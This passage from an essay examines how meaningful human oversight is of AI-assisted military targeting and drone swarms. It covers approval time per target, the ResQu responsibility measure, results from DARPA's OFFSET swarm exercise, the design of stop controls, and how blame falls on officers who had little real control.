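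More officers can help if they make different mistakes. A second officer who independently catches 30% of the remaining errors reduces them from 70 to 49, and it would take seven such officers in all to bring them below 10. If they all look at the same blurred picture with the same label, the second officer may miss exactly the errors the first one missed.

Now suppose engineers improve the machine until only 10 of its 1,000 targets are wrong. Because mistakes are now rare, the officer grows used to approving targets and catches only one of the ten. The officer has become much less useful, but mistaken attacks have fallen from 70 to 9. People who want a human decision at each attack would judge this change differently from people who want fewer mistakes.

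The officer also needs time. The United States claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. One person approving them one at a time, without a break, would have had at most 86 seconds for each.

The figure is only a rough lower bound, because staffs work in parallel. Kahn and colleagues cite a finding that twenty people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven targeting software, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If twenty people each worked a 12-hour shift and did nothing but approve targets, they would have about 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. With 2,000 people working the same shift, there would be 24 working hours for each target.

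Officers can also approve targets long before a war begins, which could give a staff weeks to study a building, although early vetting did not remove the school in Minab from the target list. So the 86 seconds don't measure how carefully the Americans looked at any one target. To judge that, outsiders would need the Pentagon to publish when officers approved each target, how long they spent on it and how many they rejected.

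### The officer's share of the outcome

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate how much of an outcome comes from the person. They define the person's share as:

Resp(Z) = H(Z / Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) ÷ H(Z)

Z is what the whole system does, such as attacking an object or leaving it alone. Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's sensor readings, Yₐ is its analysis, and Yₛ is the action it selects. The slash means "given." H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. To calculate it, one multiplies each outcome's probability by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, adds up the results and reverses the sign. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0.

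Someone who knew everything the machine had sensed, concluded and chosen might still be uncertain about the outcome. In the model, this remaining uncertainty can come only from the person, and dividing it by the total uncertainty gives the person's share. The share ranges from 0, when the machine's output always determines what happens, to 1, when the outcome has nothing to do with the machine.

Suppose the machine examines 10,000 objects and proposes 1,000 as targets, and the officer rejects 30 of them and adds none. The uncertainty about whether the system will attack an object is 0.459 bits, or 0.019 bits for somebody who knows how the machine labelled the object. The officer's decisions therefore account for about 4% of the uncertainty, although no attack happens without the officer's approval.

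To find out how the share changes as machines improve, Douer and Meyer model a weapon that sorts targets from objects that resemble them. The person and the machine each have their own evidence and a sensitivity, which measures how well that evidence separates the two groups. A rational person who knows how good the machine is needs stronger evidence to contradict a better one. As the machine improves, the person therefore contradicts it less often, and the outcome follows the machine more closely.

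In their calculations, the person's share falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and is close to 0% when the machine is three times as sensitive. If the person is three times as sensitive as the machine, the share is nearly 100%. The person's share is roughly 40 to 60% when the two are equally good, and 60 to 80% when they are equally poor.

The share also depends on values, because an officer who worries much more about killing civilians than the machine's designers did will rely on the machine less. In one case, the machine is three times as sensitive as the person. The person's share is under 10% when the person and the machine use similar thresholds for attacking, and rises to between 40 and 50% when the thresholds differ by more than a factor of ten.

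Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile." The calculation supports the narrow point that a person can have a veto and rarely affect what happens. It generously assumes that the person is rational, knows how good the machine is and has independent evidence. It also ignores time, so it can assign a human in the loop and a human on the loop the same share in the outcome, even though their shares would plainly differ if there were two seconds to veto an attack.

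But entropy measures the officer's influence, not the quality of their judgement, so an officer who rejected 30 targets at random would get the same 4% as one who found 30 real mistakes. The result also depends on which cases the calculation includes. If it includes only the 1,000 proposed targets, the machine's label is the same for all of them and cannot help predict the outcome, so the officer's share rises to 100%. Because the measure is an average, an officer who overrules the machine once in 10,000 attacks has a share of almost zero, even if that decision saves a school.

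Defenders of control set in advance can also object that, under Douer and Meyer's model, an officer who spends a week choosing the settings and then never intervenes would have a share of 0, because the settings stay the same from one attack to the next. The model is much more useful for judging what a supervisor adds once the weapon is running than for judging what the officer contributed before that.

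### One commander and a hundred robots

An officer who gives orders to groups can direct far more machines than one who examines each target. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried this in its OFFSET programme, where teams sent swarms of small drones and ground robots through mock towns. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports the measured workload of one team's two commanders at the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

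The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that displayed a model of the town, and directed the swarm with "tactics," which resemble Golden Horde's plays. To search a building, the commander selected it and chose the Surveil tactic. Software assigned suitable robots, which planned their own routes. The team wrote a mission plan beforehand, and the commander released it one phase at a time. During the main days of the exercise, the team had 81 to 93 real robots available and added 30 to 125 simulated ones.

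An algorithm rated the commander's workload from 0 to 100 every five seconds, using measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. Only 377 of 12,181 estimates, about 3%, reached the overload threshold of 60. Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with an unqualified yes.

Overload was much more common than average at some moments. On the day important visitors watched, the commander had to keep as many robots as possible moving, and 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes were in the overload range. The longest overload, just over four minutes, came the next day, while the communications network kept failing.

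Later in that shift, the commander launched a mission in strong wind, and some of the drones began to fall out of the sky. The commander's display was not receiving the drones' positions. Colleagues asked the commander to bring the drones back, but the commander could not give the order until the display worked again, and began recalling them about six minutes after the launch. Until then, people understood the problem and wanted to stop, but had no working way to do it.

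A swarm is easy to direct as long as the commander can leave the details to the software. One commander who could not trust the software to choose the robots described feeling "red lined". The software did not distinguish real drones from simulated ones, so the commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could launch a real drone near the safety crew.

The results come from only two people, both of whom had helped develop the system. An eye tracker would not fit under the headset, so Adams and colleagues had to estimate visual workload from an older model. The commander also had help from others, who swapped batteries, watched for danger and ran the network. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, which divided the work among five roles. Its commander did not directly command the swarm.

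The study's main limitation here is that it measured workload, not an officer's ability to intervene. The robots recognised their "enemies" by printed tags, and nobody tested whether a commander would notice a robot heading for the wrong target. A commander who divided an hour equally among 100 robots would have 36 seconds for each. OFFSET is good evidence that one person can direct a swarm using plays prepared in advance, but it gives little reason to think that person would catch a single robot's mistake.

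### Stopping the machine

In 2025, the US Navy had an accident that would have been obvious to any supervisor. During a test off California, an uncrewed boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized, and its captain went into the water but survived. That August, Reuters attributed the accident to software failures and human error.

A captain in that position can tell that something is wrong without a display, but a small boat can capsize before anybody finds a stop button. A limit that prevented the engine from running under tow would have been more useful than an alert operator, because it would not have depended on anyone's reactions. Settings have an advantage here, as long as somebody thinks of the right one beforehand.

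Suppose a drone is flying at 40 metres a second towards a vehicle 300 metres away when a child steps out of the vehicle. The drone will reach it in 7.5 seconds. If the video is a second late, the operator takes four seconds to understand and decide, and the command takes another second to arrive, the drone will turn away with 60 metres to spare. If the delay is two seconds longer, the drone will hit the vehicle before the command arrives.

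A stop control also has to work when the weapon malfunctions. The Fire Inhibit Switch on Aegis ships can do this because it doesn't depend on software. A stop button that is part of the weapon's software may do nothing when that software is faulty, and one that depends on a radio link can't stop a drone that has lost the link.

### Whether the officer can fairly take the blame

If the destroyer's missile kills the friendly pilot, investigators will ask why the crew did not destroy the missile in time. Blaming the crew would be unfair if a competent crew needed 16 seconds and had only 15. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare such cases to a self-driving car that suddenly hands control to its driver in difficult traffic. The driver becomes a scapegoat for a bad design, although the driver was never really in control. Researchers call a person in this position a moral crumple zone, after the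 part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Douer and Meyer describe the problem as a gap between role responsibility, which an organisation assigns to a person, and causal responsibility, which is what that person actually contributed to the outcome. An officer whose job is to approve targets has role responsibility even if the machine determines nearly every result. Douer and Meyer warn that such an officer may face unjustified legal liability and may blame themselves for deaths they could hardly have prevented.

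Their measure should not be used to decide who is to blame. The officer with a 4% share approved 70 wrong targets, and it matters whether the officer could have seen that they were wrong. If the picture showed a playground and the officer did not look, a small average share does not excuse the mistake. If the officer had only the machine's label and a few seconds, somebody else had made a careful decision impossible.

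An officer who could not have intervened may still deserve blame for an earlier choice. The captain knew when writing Rule 2 that nobody would have long to correct it. If friendly fighters were likely to fly home low over the water on that side of the ship, activating the rule without warning them was careless. But if the captain had arranged a safe corridor and the pilot's unit never received the message, activating the rule was not careless. An officer who launches a drone with no link should be judged the same way, because the officer knows before launch that they will be unable to stop it and so has reason to take more care.

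Responsibility may also lie higher up. Van Diggelen and colleagues point out that a military attack follows a long chain of decisions, which makes it hard to hold any one person responsible. Engineers set the delay on the stop command, a procurement office accepted it, and a general decided how many targets the staff had to approve by morning. Each can say that someone else could have prevented the death. Under existing law, commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes, but a machine cannot commit a crime. Criminal law also usually requires intent or recklessness, so an honest mistake may leave nobody guilty.

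Armed forces could reduce the problem by recording, before an operation, who is responsible for each of the settings, the data and the pace of approvals. They would also have to record how long each approval took and whether the stop control was working. Investigators could then distinguish an officer who ignored a clear warning from one who never had a chance to see it.

States can compensate victims without waiting for that. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars to the families of the Iranians killed on Flight 655, without admitting legal liability.
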